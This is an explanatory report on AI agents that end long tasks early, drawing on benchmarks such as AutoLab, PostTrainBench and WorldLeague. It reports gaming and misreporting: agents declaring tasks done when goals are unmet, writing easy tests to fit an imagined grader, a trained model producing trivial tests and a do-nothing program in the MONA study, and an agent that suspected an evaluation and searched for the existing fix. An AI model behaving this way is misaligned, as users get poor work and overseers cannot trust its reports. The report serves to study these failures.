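# Why Long-Running AI Agents Stop Early and Declare Success Too Soon

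## How an agent's run ends and what counts as too early

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a program, then receives the result and chooses again. Developers and researchers now give agents tasks meant to last for hours, such as training another model, speeding up a piece of software or reproducing a scientific paper. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the end. Many runs end long before the time limit because the agent stops, usually with a message that the work is complete. Users have complained of "lazy" chatbots since 2023, and an early case among agents was documented in PaperBench, a 2025 set of paper-replication tasks.

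An agent that stops with time left may simply have finished, so unused time doesn't prove it made a mistake. In a hypothetical run, an agent has a small language model, one graphics processor and ten hours. It must produce a trained model and a script that repeats the training, and the model should score as high as possible on a mathematics test. The starting model scores 10 points out of 100. After two hours the agent has its first working model, which scores 40. It saves the model and the script and writes that the task is finished, and the run ends with eight hours left.

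*PostTrainBench* (2026) is a real example of a task of this kind. It gives an agent a language model, a target test, one high-end processor, internet access and ten hours, but no starter code or training data. The agent tries to get the highest score it can. It may not train on the test questions or swap in a different model, but it can otherwise choose its own methods.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the model's actions, manages its memory and determines whether the run ends when the model stops. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call,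 such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the reply requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and queries the model again.

Anthropic's documentation for its own harness gives an example in which the model is asked to fix failing tests. The model first asks to run the tests, and three fail. It asks to read two files, then edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On its fourth turn, it writes that the bug is fixed and requests no tool, which ends the run.

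The text grows with every pass, but the model can take in only a limited amount at once, called its context window. When a long run fills the window, the harness replaces older material with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. In the ten-hour task, the words "as high a score as possible" come at the very beginning, so they could be lost this way.

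### The ways a run can end

The basic loop does not check whether the task is done. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the Copilot command-line agent, describes the software's role as "purely mechanical": it executes tools for as long as the model requests them, and the model decides when to stop. A run therefore usually ends when the model sends a message without a tool call. As Bolin notes, that message may answer the request or ask the user a question; the loop ends either way.

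Some harnesses require a more explicit signal. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a standard agent that runs until the model calls a submit tool. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, a model that stops calling tools gets a prompt to continue or, if it believes the task is complete, to submit. GitHub's software has one event for the end of the loop and another for the model's declaration that it has fulfilled the task. In unattended operation, it sends the model back to work if the declaration is missing. Either design would catch an agent that stopped by accident, but neither would keep the agent in the invented run working for long, because that agent believes it has finished and can give the required signal.

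A run also ends when the agent uses up its declared budget of time, steps or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Anthropic's harness can cap the number of turns or the money spent. UK AISI offers limits on clock time, working time and messages. An agent can use up its budget and get very little done. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 36 research and engineering tasks with limits of two to twelve hours. On one task with a two-hour limit, Kimi K2.6 timed out in all three attempts after two to eleven steps, having spent the time on long chains of reasoning.

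Runs also end when a server returns an error, a response is garbled or the machine the agent works on fails. These crashes are weak evidence about the agent's judgment, and careful studies exclude them.

An agent may also ask a question when no one is there to answer. Asking for approval before an expensive training job is sensible in a chat, but in an unattended run the question either ends the loop at once, because it contains no tool call, or leaves the agent idle until the time limit.

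A self-stop is an ending that the agent brings about, rather than one forced by the budget or a fault. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used text-matching rules to sort the final messages of 443 self-stops on AutoLab tasks. In 86.7%, the agent made a completion claim, a final statement that the task was done. In 5.0%, it announced a next step and its turn then ended. In 4.3%, it wrote a tool call as ordinary text, and in 1.6% it waited for approval from an absent user. The remaining 2.5% fit none of these descriptions. In about one self-stop in nine, therefore, the agent had not decided to finish, and better judgment about the work would not have prevented the stop.

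How runs end also depends on the time limit. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 46 tasks to carry out through typed commands, with 90 minutes for each. Of the 660 runs that fell short of the pass mark, 518 reached the time limit with the agent still working, 124 ended because the agent chose to stop, and the rest ended because of faults in the harness. On AutoLab, by contrast, most runs end because the agent stops. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks and many of their models, but the time limit alone can turn one kind of ending into the other. The agent in the invented run stopped two hours into its ten-hour limit, so with a 90-minute limit the run would have counted as a timeout.

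### Definite and open-ended tasks

A definite task ends once the work meets all of its requirements. An example is repairing a program so that it passes a given set of tests. In an open-ended task, the goal is to raise something measurable, such as speed, accuracy or a score, as high as possible.

Definitions of early stopping mostly address the definite kind. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines premature termination as stopping before the agent has fully completed the task. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that ends before all logically required steps have run, because it has judged by partial signs of success. Its example is a team of agents that produced a design and halted, assuming the task was complete, before the agents responsible for building and checking the design had started.

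An agent can also stop too late on a definite task. Bi and colleagues list this as a separate failure, and *Termination Lag* (2026) measures it in coding agents by finding when a run's patch (its change to the program) is already correct. Continuing past that point can do harm as well as waste money. *Termination Lag* cites work by Kim and colleagues in which later edits destroyed a correct fix. The right moment to stop is therefore fairly exact. It comes when the work meets every requirement and the agent has good reason to think so.

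Open-ended tasks have no such moment. AutoLab's speed tasks are scored 0 for the speed of the starting program, 0.5 for matching a human expert's solution, which the agent never sees, and up to 1 for anything faster. In one task, the agent has to speed up attention, a calculation at the core of language models. The starting program takes about 750 milliseconds and the human solution takes 100. The best attempts of several strong models levelled off between 50 and 80 milliseconds, faster than the human solution. Claude Opus 4.6 kept going and reached 18 milliseconds, after 44 rounds of measuring and editing in roughly 40 minutes. A test that only checks whether the program works would score all of these results the same.

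For such tasks "too early" has to refer to the value of more work. Zheng and colleagues give it a precise form. Divide the remaining time into short steps. Let π be the chance that the next step brings a new best score, μ the expected size of that improvement, and c the cost of the step, expressed in points. If

π × μ > c,

then stopping throws value away. In their model μ never shrinks as headroom grows, headroom being the distance between the run's best score so far and a reference level for the task. Suppose that other agents reach 65 points on the invented task, so that a run at 40 has a headroom of 25. Suppose also that the next half hour has a 30% chance of an improvement and that improvements average 8 points. The expected gain is 2.4 points, and stopping is a mistake unless half an hour costs more than that. It remains a mistake if the half hour would, by bad luck, have brought nothing.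 The calculation assumes that the grader keeps the best version handed in, so that a failed experiment costs only time.

A single recorded run gives limited evidence of what might happen in eight more hours. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code trained four successive versions of a model for a school mathematics test. The score rose from 0.10 to 0.65 within four hours, and the agent then kept adjusting the training and the data.

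Whether a stop is premature depends largely on c, which varies by user and which instructions seldom state. A researcher who has reserved a processor for ten hours loses almost nothing if the agent uses all of them, while a company that pays for every token may welcome an early finish. Anthropic's documentation recommends setting a budget because, without limits, a request such as "improve this codebase" can run long.

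An agent stops prematurely if it ends its own run while required work is unfinished, or while further work would be worth more than the resources it would use. By that definition, the agent in the invented run stopped too early, given any reasonable value for the eight hours.

### Unfinished work, unused time and false claims

Accounts of early stopping often treat three different behaviours as one: stopping before the required work is done, stopping when the work could be improved and time remains, and falsely claiming that the work is complete. Small changes to the invented run show how they differ.

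As first described, the run shows only that the agent left time unused. The model and the script both exist, so no required item is missing. The closing message isn't plainly false either, because "finished" is true of those two items and has no clear meaning for a score that should be as high as possible. If the agent had written that no better score was attainable, someone could have checked that claim.

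Now suppose the instruction had asked for any model above 35 points, together with the script, and the agent had stopped after two hours, reporting that the model was ready but the script was not. The model's score of 40 is high enough and the report is honest, but required work remains unfinished. An agent that writes "next I will prepare the script" and then ends its turn also leaves the script unfinished without making a false claim.

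A false claim of completion implies that something required is missing, but an agent can make one without stopping early. It might record in its notes at hour six that the script is complete, although the script fails when run, and then keep tuning the model until the ten hours are up. Forcing agents to work longer would not prevent such claims.

Measurements can blur the distinction again. Li and colleagues found 14 runs that they call "false finishes", in which the agent stopped by itself with a score of at least 0.75 but below the pass mark. On a single task, seven different models stopped between 0.80 and 0.87, each with about 20 minutes left. Li and colleagues interpret this as weak self-checking, and the similar scores do suggest that the models all overlooked the same defects. But the label depends only on the score and how the run ended, not on what the agent wrote. Most of the marks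 also come from hidden cases that the agent cannot run. Some of these agents may have met every requirement they could check, in which case stopping was a mistake but did not make their reports dishonest.

### Three candidate explanations

An agent with eight hours left might submit its first working model for any of three reasons. It may misjudge how good its work is, how much better the work could be, or how much time remains. It may have learned to finish quickly during post-training, the stage after a model's initial large-scale training on text, when developers reward it for completing tasks. If those tasks are mostly short, the model may carry the habit into long ones. Or it may lack goal persistence, meaning that it understands the goal at the start but does not keep acting on it over hundreds of steps, and so settles for a model that works instead of pursuing the highest possible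 score.

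## How often agents stop early and how much of their budget they leave

Most studies measure how often an agent ends its own run and how much of the declared budget it has used by then. Few estimate whether it should have kept working. Both measures vary with the task, the time limit and the harness, so each study's design matters as much as its main result.

### AutoLab and the case for persistence

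The most detailed figures come from AutoLab, a set of 36 tasks that Xu and colleagues published in June 2026. In fifteen of them, the agent has to speed up ordinary software, such as a sorting or encryption routine. Ten are puzzles with a measurable answer, seven involve training or running AI models, and four involve programs for graphics processors. Each task starts from a program that works but performs poorly. The agent can test its changes with a local script as often as it likes, and a separate grader computes the final score using inputs the agent cannot see. Twenty-five tasks have a two-hour limit, and one, training a small language model from scratch, has a twelve-hour limit.

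The scoring rule determines how much an early stop can cost. For the speed tasks, the score is

½ × log(B / t) / log(B / H),

where B is the running time of the starting program, H that of the human expert's solution and t that of the agent's solution. Scores cannot go below 0 or above 1. In the attention task, with B at 750 milliseconds and H at 100, each halving of the running time adds about 0.17, whether the agent goes from 100 milliseconds to 50 or from 50 to 25. A late improvement therefore counts for as much as an early one of the same proportion.

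Most of the other tasks are scored linearly, from 0 at the starting point to 1 at the human result. The language-model task measures perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The starting point is 25 and the human result is 18, so a perplexity of 20 earns 0.71. An agent that reaches 18 gets full marks, so it loses nothing by stopping there.

Each of the 17 models attempted every task three times in the same harness. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.68, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.50. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 averaged only 0.36 and 0.35. Xu and colleagues attribute these two results mainly to premature stopping rather than a lack of ability, because both models' runs were much shorter than most. In its best attempt at the attention task, Grok 4.20 ran the evaluation script once and then stopped.

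By contrast, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Hunyuan 3 Preview and Qwen 3.6 Plus frequently used up the whole budget without submitting a final solution. In nine of its twelve attempts at the four graphics-processor tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro had taken fewer than ten actions when time ran out, and its average score on those tasks was zero.

This split describes tendencies and does not count early stops. Xu and colleagues read all 302 runs that scored zero, about a quarter of the 1,188 runs by the 11 main models, and sorted them by cause. One category is timeouts. Another, which they call a capability gap, combines agents that gave up early with agents whose solutions were wrong. The sample also excludes runs that stopped early but scored above zero.

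Across models, the average score rose with the number of steps and the running time. Xu and colleagues conclude that persistence, meaning repeated measuring and editing, predicts the final score better than the quality of the first attempt does. They give no correlation coefficient for either, and some models fit the pattern badly. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with a median of 12 steps per run, compared with 57 for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro often worked to the time limit but came sixth of the 11 main models, partly because it spent much of that time thinking between actions.

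It is also uncertain whether working longer causes better results. Models may continue because they are still finding improvements and stop because they have run out of ideas, so comparing different models cannot separate persistence from skill.

### Self-stops measured model by model

Zheng and colleagues provide the count that the first AutoLab study lacks. They ran seven models, some of them newer, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, three times each on the same 36 tasks in one shared harness. They set aside 91 of the 756 runs because of technical interruptions or incomplete records, which left 665 runs and 1,349 hours of agent work. The logs show how each run ended. Zheng and colleagues also ran the grader on every version the agents saved as they worked, so they know how each run's score changed over time.

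Agents ended 65.6% of these runs themselves, and half of those stops came before 32% of the budget had passed, or 38 minutes into a two-hour task. An average of 81% of runs were still going between 10% and 35% of the way through the budget, compared with 44% over the last 40% of the budget.

The share of self-stops falls from 65.6% to 59% if the excluded runs are counted, bringing the total to 756, because a crash can cut off a run before the agent has had the chance to stop. Some self-stops were also accidents, such as a tool call written as ordinary text. Without those, agents deliberately ended about 58% of the 665 runs. With either adjustment, the agent's own choice is still the most common ending.

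The differences between models are much larger than either adjustment:

| Model | Runs ended by the agent | Median share of budget used, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 0.64 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 0.95 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 0.99 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 1.00 |

The right-hand column covers every run, including those that reached the time limit. GLM-5.2 ended fewer than half of its runs itself, so its median run used the whole budget. DeepSeek V4 Pro and LongCat-2.0 ended slightly more than half of theirs, yet their medians are close to 1. A reader who saw only the medians might conclude that models like these never stop early. By contrast, GPT-5.5 ended nearly every run itself, and its typical run on a two-hour task lasted about 25 minutes.

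Two of the models also appear in the earlier AutoLab study, and the results broadly agree. DeepSeek V4 Pro frequently timed out in the first study. In the second study, it ended slightly more than half of its runs itself, but usually late. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which took few steps in Xu and colleagues' tests, was among the earliest to stop in the second study. GPT-5.5 behaved much as GPT-5.4 did.

A model that often stops early can still perform well while it is running. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 improve their scores faster than the other five models during the time they use, which is one reason rankings change when the comparison excludes unused time.

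Zheng and colleagues also analysed 1,517 runs from FrontierSWE, another team's public benchmark of 34 software-engineering tasks with a 20-hour limit. The runs were by nine models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6. Of these runs, 77.4% ended before the limit, and those stopped at a median of 53% of the allowed time. The share that ended early ranged from 38% to 100% across models.

FrontierSWE's records do not show why a run ended, so the 77.4% could include crashes as well as runs the agent chose to end. Crashes are probably few, because 98.5% of the early endings came shortly after the agent submitted work for grading, as expected if it meant that submission to be final.

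The FrontierSWE agents used a larger fraction of their time than the AutoLab agents that stopped, but they can leave more hours unused. An agent that stops at the FrontierSWE median has worked for more than ten and a half hours and leaves over nine unused, while one that stops at the AutoLab median on a two-hour task leaves about 80 minutes. A fixed inability to work past the first hour therefore cannot explain why the FrontierSWE agents stop.

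### Ten hours to train a model

*PostTrainBench* shows how agents behave when they are told how much time they have. Its instructions state the ten-hour maximum and that no user will respond, and they name a script that reports the time remaining. The full benchmark has 28 tasks, which pair each of four starting models with each of seven tests in subjects from school mathematics to medical advice.

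Most agents finished well before the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically ended their runs within two to three hours. GPT-5.3 Codex averaged 53 minutes, or 9% of the time allowed, at its medium setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts. At the high setting in the same harness, its average run rose to 99 minutes and its score rose from 13.8% to 17.8%.

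More reasoning did not always improve scores. GPT-5.1 Codex Max took about four hours at medium effort and five and a half at high effort, but its average score was lower at high effort. *PostTrainBench* suggests that the extra text filled the context window more often and forced the harness to summarise more of the run. But the scores at medium effort varied widely, so the difference may be noise.

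Some agents do use their time. Claude Opus 4.5 regularly checked how much it had left. In one run, it had to make a small model better at writing code. Its first training job used 203,178 examples and hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent saw that it had just under four hours left and cut the training data to 20,000 examples. That job finished, and the resulting model solved 28.7% of the test problems. With 48 minutes left, the agent started another round, which raised the score to 37.3%. The run ended after 9 hours and 20 minutes.

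Some of the short runs failed outright. Many runs by Qwen3 Max ended after 30 minutes to three hours without producing a valid trained model, the one thing the task required, even though they had at least seven hours left.

The benchmark's team also varied the time limit. With a one-hour limit, the agents averaged about 10–12%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models. Scores rose with longer limits, but Claude Opus 4.5 levelled off at around five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten. The team then tried 20-hour runs but abandoned them because agents often stopped well before hour ten.

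If an agent works for the same amount of time under a longer limit, the fraction of the budget it uses depends partly on the limit. An agent that always works for three hours uses 30% of a ten-hour budget and 15% of a 20-hour one. The result also counts against a simple version of the idea that agents pace themselves to fill the time available. It is weak evidence, though, because the team discontinued the experiment and described the outcome only in general terms.

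### Finishing too soon and never finishing

The tasks so far mostly have open-ended goals. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) measures how agents end their runs when they have a definite task, which is to build a program to a specification. Each of its 104 tasks gives the agent an empty folder and a document of about 18,800 tokens that describes an existing Python library. The agent has to write the entire library. The grader then runs the original project's tests, which the agent never sees. The agent can take any number of turns, or passes through the agent loop.

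Most of the models ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness with a "finish" tool for declaring the work done. The study counts a run as an early termination if the agent calls that tool in fewer than 100 turns. A non-finish is a run in which the agent never calls the tool, either because it stops to wait for a user or because the session times out.

Qwen3-Thinking terminated early in 49.0% of tasks and never finished in another 46.2%. GPT-5 terminated early in 13.4% and never finished in 84.5%. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 were 0% and 1.9%.

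The GPT-5 runs that *NL2Repo-Bench* classed as "never finishing" had usually stopped early. Typically, GPT-5 set up part of the library, asked whether it should proceed, and got no answer. Its runs averaged 78 turns, against 181 for Claude Sonnet 4. AutoLab's terms would class the same ending as a self-stop, and a very early one. GPT-5 may have learned to work with a person present, which is the interpretation *NL2Repo-Bench* favours. The behaviour was much rarer in the AutoLab runs that Zheng and colleagues studied, though the models, tasks and harness were all different.

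The threshold of 100 turns is a rough measure of "too early", because a small library might need fewer turns and the count doesn't measure whether the work was complete. The threshold has some support, since scores rose steadily as the team raised the cap on turns from 50 to 200, so work done after the hundredth turn is often useful.

The larger problem is that an agent can have a low rate of early stopping, measured by turns, and still leave a great deal of work unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4, the most persistent model in the study, has an early-termination rate of zero, and it called the finish tool in all but two of the 104 tasks. Only five of its libraries passed every test, so in at least 97 tasks it declared the work finished when the library still had a defect. Under the stricter definition of a premature stop, with required work still open, it stopped prematurely nearly every time. It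 could not run the hidden tests, so it may not have been able to detect many of these defects, and more turns might not have removed them.

### Newer models and physical tasks

Most of the evidence comes from research and software tasks, but the pattern extends to agents that control robots. *Benchmarking Physical Agency* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) introduced WorldLeague, a set of 60 simulated robot tasks. In one, the robot has to turn a cutting board to fit it into a narrow kitchen slot. In another, it has to clear a work surface, deliver an apple and clear the surface again if something has since blocked it. Eight of the systems tested are models that take in images and text, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. These models choose the robot's movements one at a time, with a budget of 10 to 342 decisions depending on the task, and can end the run by declaring it done.

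These eight models made 480 runs. In 279 of them, or 58%, the agent's declaration ended the run. The agent had met the physical goal in only 41 of these. In another 42 it had earned some credit but left a requirement unmet or broken a constraint, and in 196 it had earned none. The other 201 runs used up their budget without reaching the goal.

In 85% of the cases where an agent declared the task done, it had not met the goal. Because the tasks have definite goals, these agents stopped with required work left to do. All 201 runs that used the full budget also failed, which suggests that many of the agents could not have done the task even with more decisions. But some tasks require the declaration itself, so an agent that never makes one fails those tasks whatever the robot has done.

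The totals also combine models of very different ability. Claude Fable 5.2 reached the goal on 13 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol on nine and GPT-6 Astra on eight, while the two weakest models reached it on one each. The overall rate of failed declarations therefore cannot be used to estimate the rate for the newest models. These models still missed most of the goals, and even Fable scored zero on 35 of the 60 tasks.

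Misunderstanding the scene does not explain all of the failures. After each run, Zhou and colleagues asked the model questions about the scene and what had happened in it. The model answered every question correctly in 347 runs, but 249 of those runs had earned no credit for the physical task.

### What the harness does to the comparison

How often a model stops early depends on the harness it runs in. The clearest case is a harness that doesn't let the agent stop. Zheng and colleagues cite EdgeBench, a set of 51 long tasks, as an example. If a model tried to quit after twenty minutes, EdgeBench would show no early stop, but on AutoLab the attempt would end the run.

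Less obvious differences can also matter. Xu and colleagues ran four models on 25 AutoLab tasks in two additional harnesses, pi-mono and mini-swe-agent. Mini-swe-agent was built for short code repairs, and models in it tended to submit too soon. Xu and colleagues therefore instructed the agent not to submit at the first pass, and to keep going until it had used a meaningful part of its budget or reached the human result.

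Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 in pi-mono and 0.64 in the modified mini-swe-agent. This 0.43 gap is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the 11 main models in the full benchmark. The cost of an attempt rose from $0.40 to $2.05, which is consistent with the agent doing more rounds of work. The experiment changed the software and the instructions together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

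GPT-5.4 reacted differently: it did best of the four in pi-mono, with 0.50, and scored 0.03 less in the modified mini-swe-agent than in AutoLab's standard harness. Two weaker models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiMo V2.5, gained 0.13 and 0.20 from the same change. These results weaken the claim that premature stopping is the main reason for GPT-5.4's low rank. If it were, an instruction to keep going should have helped this model more than most. GPT-5.4 may have ignored the instruction, or it may have worked for longer and found little to improve. The average scores alone don't show which.

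The harness seems to have little effect on some other models. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed between 39.2% and 40.2% of the tests in three different harnesses. In *PostTrainBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% in Anthropic's own harness and 17.3% in an open-source one, whereas GPT-5.1 Codex Max fell from 19.7% in OpenAI's harness to 7.7% in the open-source one. A model that keeps working without being prompted to may depend less on its harness, but these results only compare scores, and neither benchmark reports how the stop rate changed from one harness to another.

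A reasonable decision by the agent can end a run early because of how the harness works. Claude Code can run a job in the background while the agent does something else. In an unattended run, the job stops after the agent's last message, though the agent may assume it will continue. An agent that starts a five-hour training job and reports that training is under way could lose the result. *PostTrainBench* added an instruction, for Claude Code only, telling the agent to make sure every process had finished before it wrote its final message.

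The information a harness gives the model also affects when it stops. In two comparisons, each with a single run per condition, GPT-6.1 Sol worked longer when it had less information. Zhou and colleagues gave it an object-placement task with full reports on whether each movement had succeeded, and it declared the task done at decision 41. When they hid the reports, it continued to the limit of 52 decisions with the placement still unconfirmed. On a different task, the model stopped at decision 74 when it could read its saved notes and used all 94 decisions when it could not. It satisfied three of the four placement checks in both versions, so the extra 20 decisions did not raise its score.

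Comparisons between benchmarks are less reliable than comparisons within one. The 97% for GPT-5.5 and the 38% for GLM-5.2 come from the same tasks, limits and harness, so the difference very probably reflects the models. The 66% on AutoLab and the 77% on FrontierSWE come from different tasks, limits and harnesses. Zheng and colleagues recommend that benchmarks publish each score with the fraction of the budget used, record why every run ended, and state whether the harness ends a run when the agent decides to stop.

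## Stopping after the first passing result

A passing test is an obvious place for an agent to stop, even if the test covers only part of the task. In the ten-hour training task described earlier, the agent might check that its script runs and that the model answers a few sample questions. Both checks could pass after two hours without showing whether the model could score higher.

An agent can stop early by relying on a check that is easier than the task itself. It reads the task and guesses how someone will check the result, then writes a similar check or runs one that came with the task. When that check passes, the agent saves or submits the work and ends the run with a closing message. It mistakenly treats a partial check as if it covered everything the user asked for.

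### An imagined grader

Fu describes this sequence in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, drawing on experience training and evaluating large coding agents. The agents worked out in their written reasoning which tests the evaluation would probably run, wrote a couple of easy tests, and declared the task done as soon as these passed. They had not tested unusual inputs or met the real requirement. On office tasks, they guessed roughly what the user expected and, after very few steps, returned work that barely met it, although they could have done considerably better.

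Fu explains the behaviour as reward seeking, a term from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. It means the degree to which a model forms a picture of its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Small clues can shape that picture. In a case Fu retells from Cursor, which makes a coding tool, an agent tried to reproduce a software bug reported in 2019 but failed because its copy of the software already contained the fix. The agent inferred that the task was probably an evaluation and looked for the existing fix instead of working one out.

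A single practitioner's report can show that the behaviour occurs, but not how common it is among agents in general. The agents' written reasoning makes Fu's interpretation more credible than the finished code alone would, because an agent that was simply bad at testing might also write easy tests but would have no need to speculate about the evaluation first. Fu also writes that the behaviour tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable. Confirming this would require comparing many models on the same tasks. Strong models differed widely in how often they ended their own AutoLab runs, so capability is unlikely to be the only factor. Fu considers it unclear why the behaviour arises; one possibility is that training teaches agents to guess what the grader will accept.

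### A test for the empty list

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) reproduced the first part of the sequence in a controlled experiment at Google DeepMind. They trained a model on short Python problems in two steps. First, the model wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. Another language model scored these tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Then the model wrote the program and earned up to 1 point based on how many of its own tests the program passed. The researchers kept a separate set of better tests to measure whether the program solved the problem.

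Fu illustrates the result with a test for the empty list. Suppose the problem asks for a function that picks out the even numbers in a list. The model writes a test whose input and correct output are both empty lists. The test is valid, since any correct solution would pass it. The model then writes a function that always returns an empty list. This function passes the test, but given the numbers 3, 4 and 6, it returns an empty list instead of 4 and 6.

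The model can extend the trick to all ten tests by using lists of only odd numbers, because the correct output is then always an empty list. Farquhar and colleagues report this kind of strategy, in which every test has the same correct output, so a trivial program passes them all.

The scoring explains why training favours easy tests. A model that writes ten varied, correct tests and a program that passes six of them earns 1 point for the tests and 0.6 for the program, or 1.6 in total, ignoring some small penalties. With ten easy tests and a trivial program, it earns 2. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the model for the total, so it pushes the model towards easy tests. MONA, the alternative method in the paper, rewards each step only for its own score. Varied tests and easy tests both earn 1 point in the first step, so the model gains nothing by making the tests easy.

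Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with each method. Ordinary training produced programs that did very well on the models' own tests and badly on the separate ones. The programs from MONA training did less well on the models' own tests but better on the separate ones. Both methods used the same scores, which is good evidence that the models wrote easy tests because doing so raised the score for the later step.

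The experiment provides less evidence about stopping, because each attempt had exactly two steps and the model never had to decide when to finish. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that this probably affected how it learned. The model's own tests also counted towards its reward. On AutoLab, by contrast, a separate grader determines the score, so an agent gains nothing by writing itself an easy test.

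### Stops follow submissions

Zheng and colleagues used records of longer runs on AutoLab and FrontierSWE to test two explanations for why agents stop. If agents stop because they have run out of improvements, a stop should be more likely after a long stretch without progress. If they stop because the work is already good, a stop should be more likely when the score is high.

Some models stop early on everything and some tasks leave less to improve, so Zheng and colleagues compared only runs of the same model on the same task at the same moment. They divided each time budget into 40 steps, so a step on a two-hour task lasts three minutes. For example, three runs by one model might all be an hour into the same task. The first submitted something two minutes ago, the second submitted something twenty minutes ago, and the third has the highest score. The researchers would check which of them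 stop in the next three minutes. Repeating this across all the models, tasks and moments shows how stopping relates to the time since the last submission and to the score.

The time since an agent's last improvement did not predict stopping once Zheng and colleagues accounted for the time since its last submission, which on AutoLab means a version of the work that the agent saved. Without that adjustment, agents were unexpectedly more likely to stop soon after an improvement. Each doubling of the time since the last improvement lowered the odds of a stop by about 41% on AutoLab and 35% on FrontierSWE. But every recorded improvement is also a submission, so an agent that improved recently had also submitted recently.

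The time since the last submission did predict stopping. A run that had gone 2.7 times as long as another without submitting was less likely to stop in the next step, by 1.65 percentage points on AutoLab and 2.54 on FrontierSWE. An extra ten points of score changed the chance of stopping by less than a tenth of a percentage point on either benchmark. The estimates for recent improvement are less precise, particularly on FrontierSWE, so recent improvement could still have a modest effect.

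Most of the final submissions were not improvements either. The last submission before a stop set a new best score 26% of the time on AutoLab and 30% on FrontierSWE, compared with 47% and 44% for the other submissions in the same runs. On FrontierSWE, nearly half of the final submissions scored exactly the same as the one before.

On these benchmarks, agents seldom stop at the first result that works. AutoLab agents saved an average of about nine versions per run. They stopped within one step after a new best version only 6% of the time, compared with 14–16% after other versions. Often, an agent gets something working, tries some changes and stops after saving one that did not help. Some models come closer to stopping at the first working result. Among FrontierSWE runs with complete grade records, 60% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's had at most one submission, while all of Claude Fable 5.1's had more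 than one. The 60% is probably too high, because runs with few submissions are more likely to have complete records.

Agents may stop after submitting work because they had already decided to finish and usually save their work first, not because submitting triggers the stop. Zheng and colleagues used keywords to identify AutoLab saves that appeared to be wrapping up the work, about a fifth of the total. Agents stopped within one step after 31% of these saves and 5% of the others. Some of the link between saving and stopping therefore probably comes from agents that save because they have decided to stop. The logs don't record what prompted that decision, but a high score or a long stretch without progress explains little of it.

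Some evidence suggests that agents stop when their work looks good enough. On FrontierSWE, agents were about 7 percentage points more likely to stop in the next step after a submission took their run above the median final score of other models. Passing the 75th percentile had no detectable effect. The agents presumably didn't know the other models' scores, so the median is only a proxy for a respectable result. AutoLab showed no clear effect at the median, but agents were slightly more likely to stop after a submission if the run's earlier score was already high.

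### When the check covers only part of the task

A passing check is a good reason to stop only if it covers the whole task. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading a small check can be. In ten of its tasks, a coding agent has to build another agent from scratch, such as one that translates scientific documents. The coding agent receives written requirements and two example cases, and it can submit versions of its work to see how they score on the examples. Six hidden cases then test the finished agent, and some of them cover written requirements that the examples don't.

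Runs that ended development scoring at least 90 out of 100 on the examples produced agents that averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. Some drop was expected because selecting high-scoring runs also selects lucky ones, but luck can hardly account for 80 points. Wang and colleagues found that the coding agents had often fitted their work to the two examples, and that some code looked complete but did nothing when it ran. Giving the coding agents more examples or telling them to test their work left the hidden scores low, so a larger visible check would not have solved the problem by itself.

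In a workplace, an agent may first have to find out the requirements. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) presents 101 programming assignments set in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a short handover note and has to collect the rest from colleagues and company records. According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German trade-press article, the agent has eight hours, and the reference solutions average nearly 3,000 lines of new code. An assignment counts as complete only if all of its tests pass.

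The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour. Opus completed seven assignments and Astra eight, which is less than 8% of the total. None of the other nine models completed more than one.

An agent can have a low completion rate without stopping too soon. Suppose an assignment had ten independent requirements and the agent had a 63% chance of meeting each. It would meet all ten only about 1% of the time, however long it worked. In a second experiment, the researchers gave Astra all the requirements at the start. The share of tests it passed rose to nearly 79%, but the number of assignments it completed stayed at eight. In the ten-requirement example, the same rise would lift the completion rate from 1% to about 9%. Missing information therefore explains many of the failed tests but not why Astra completed so few assignments.

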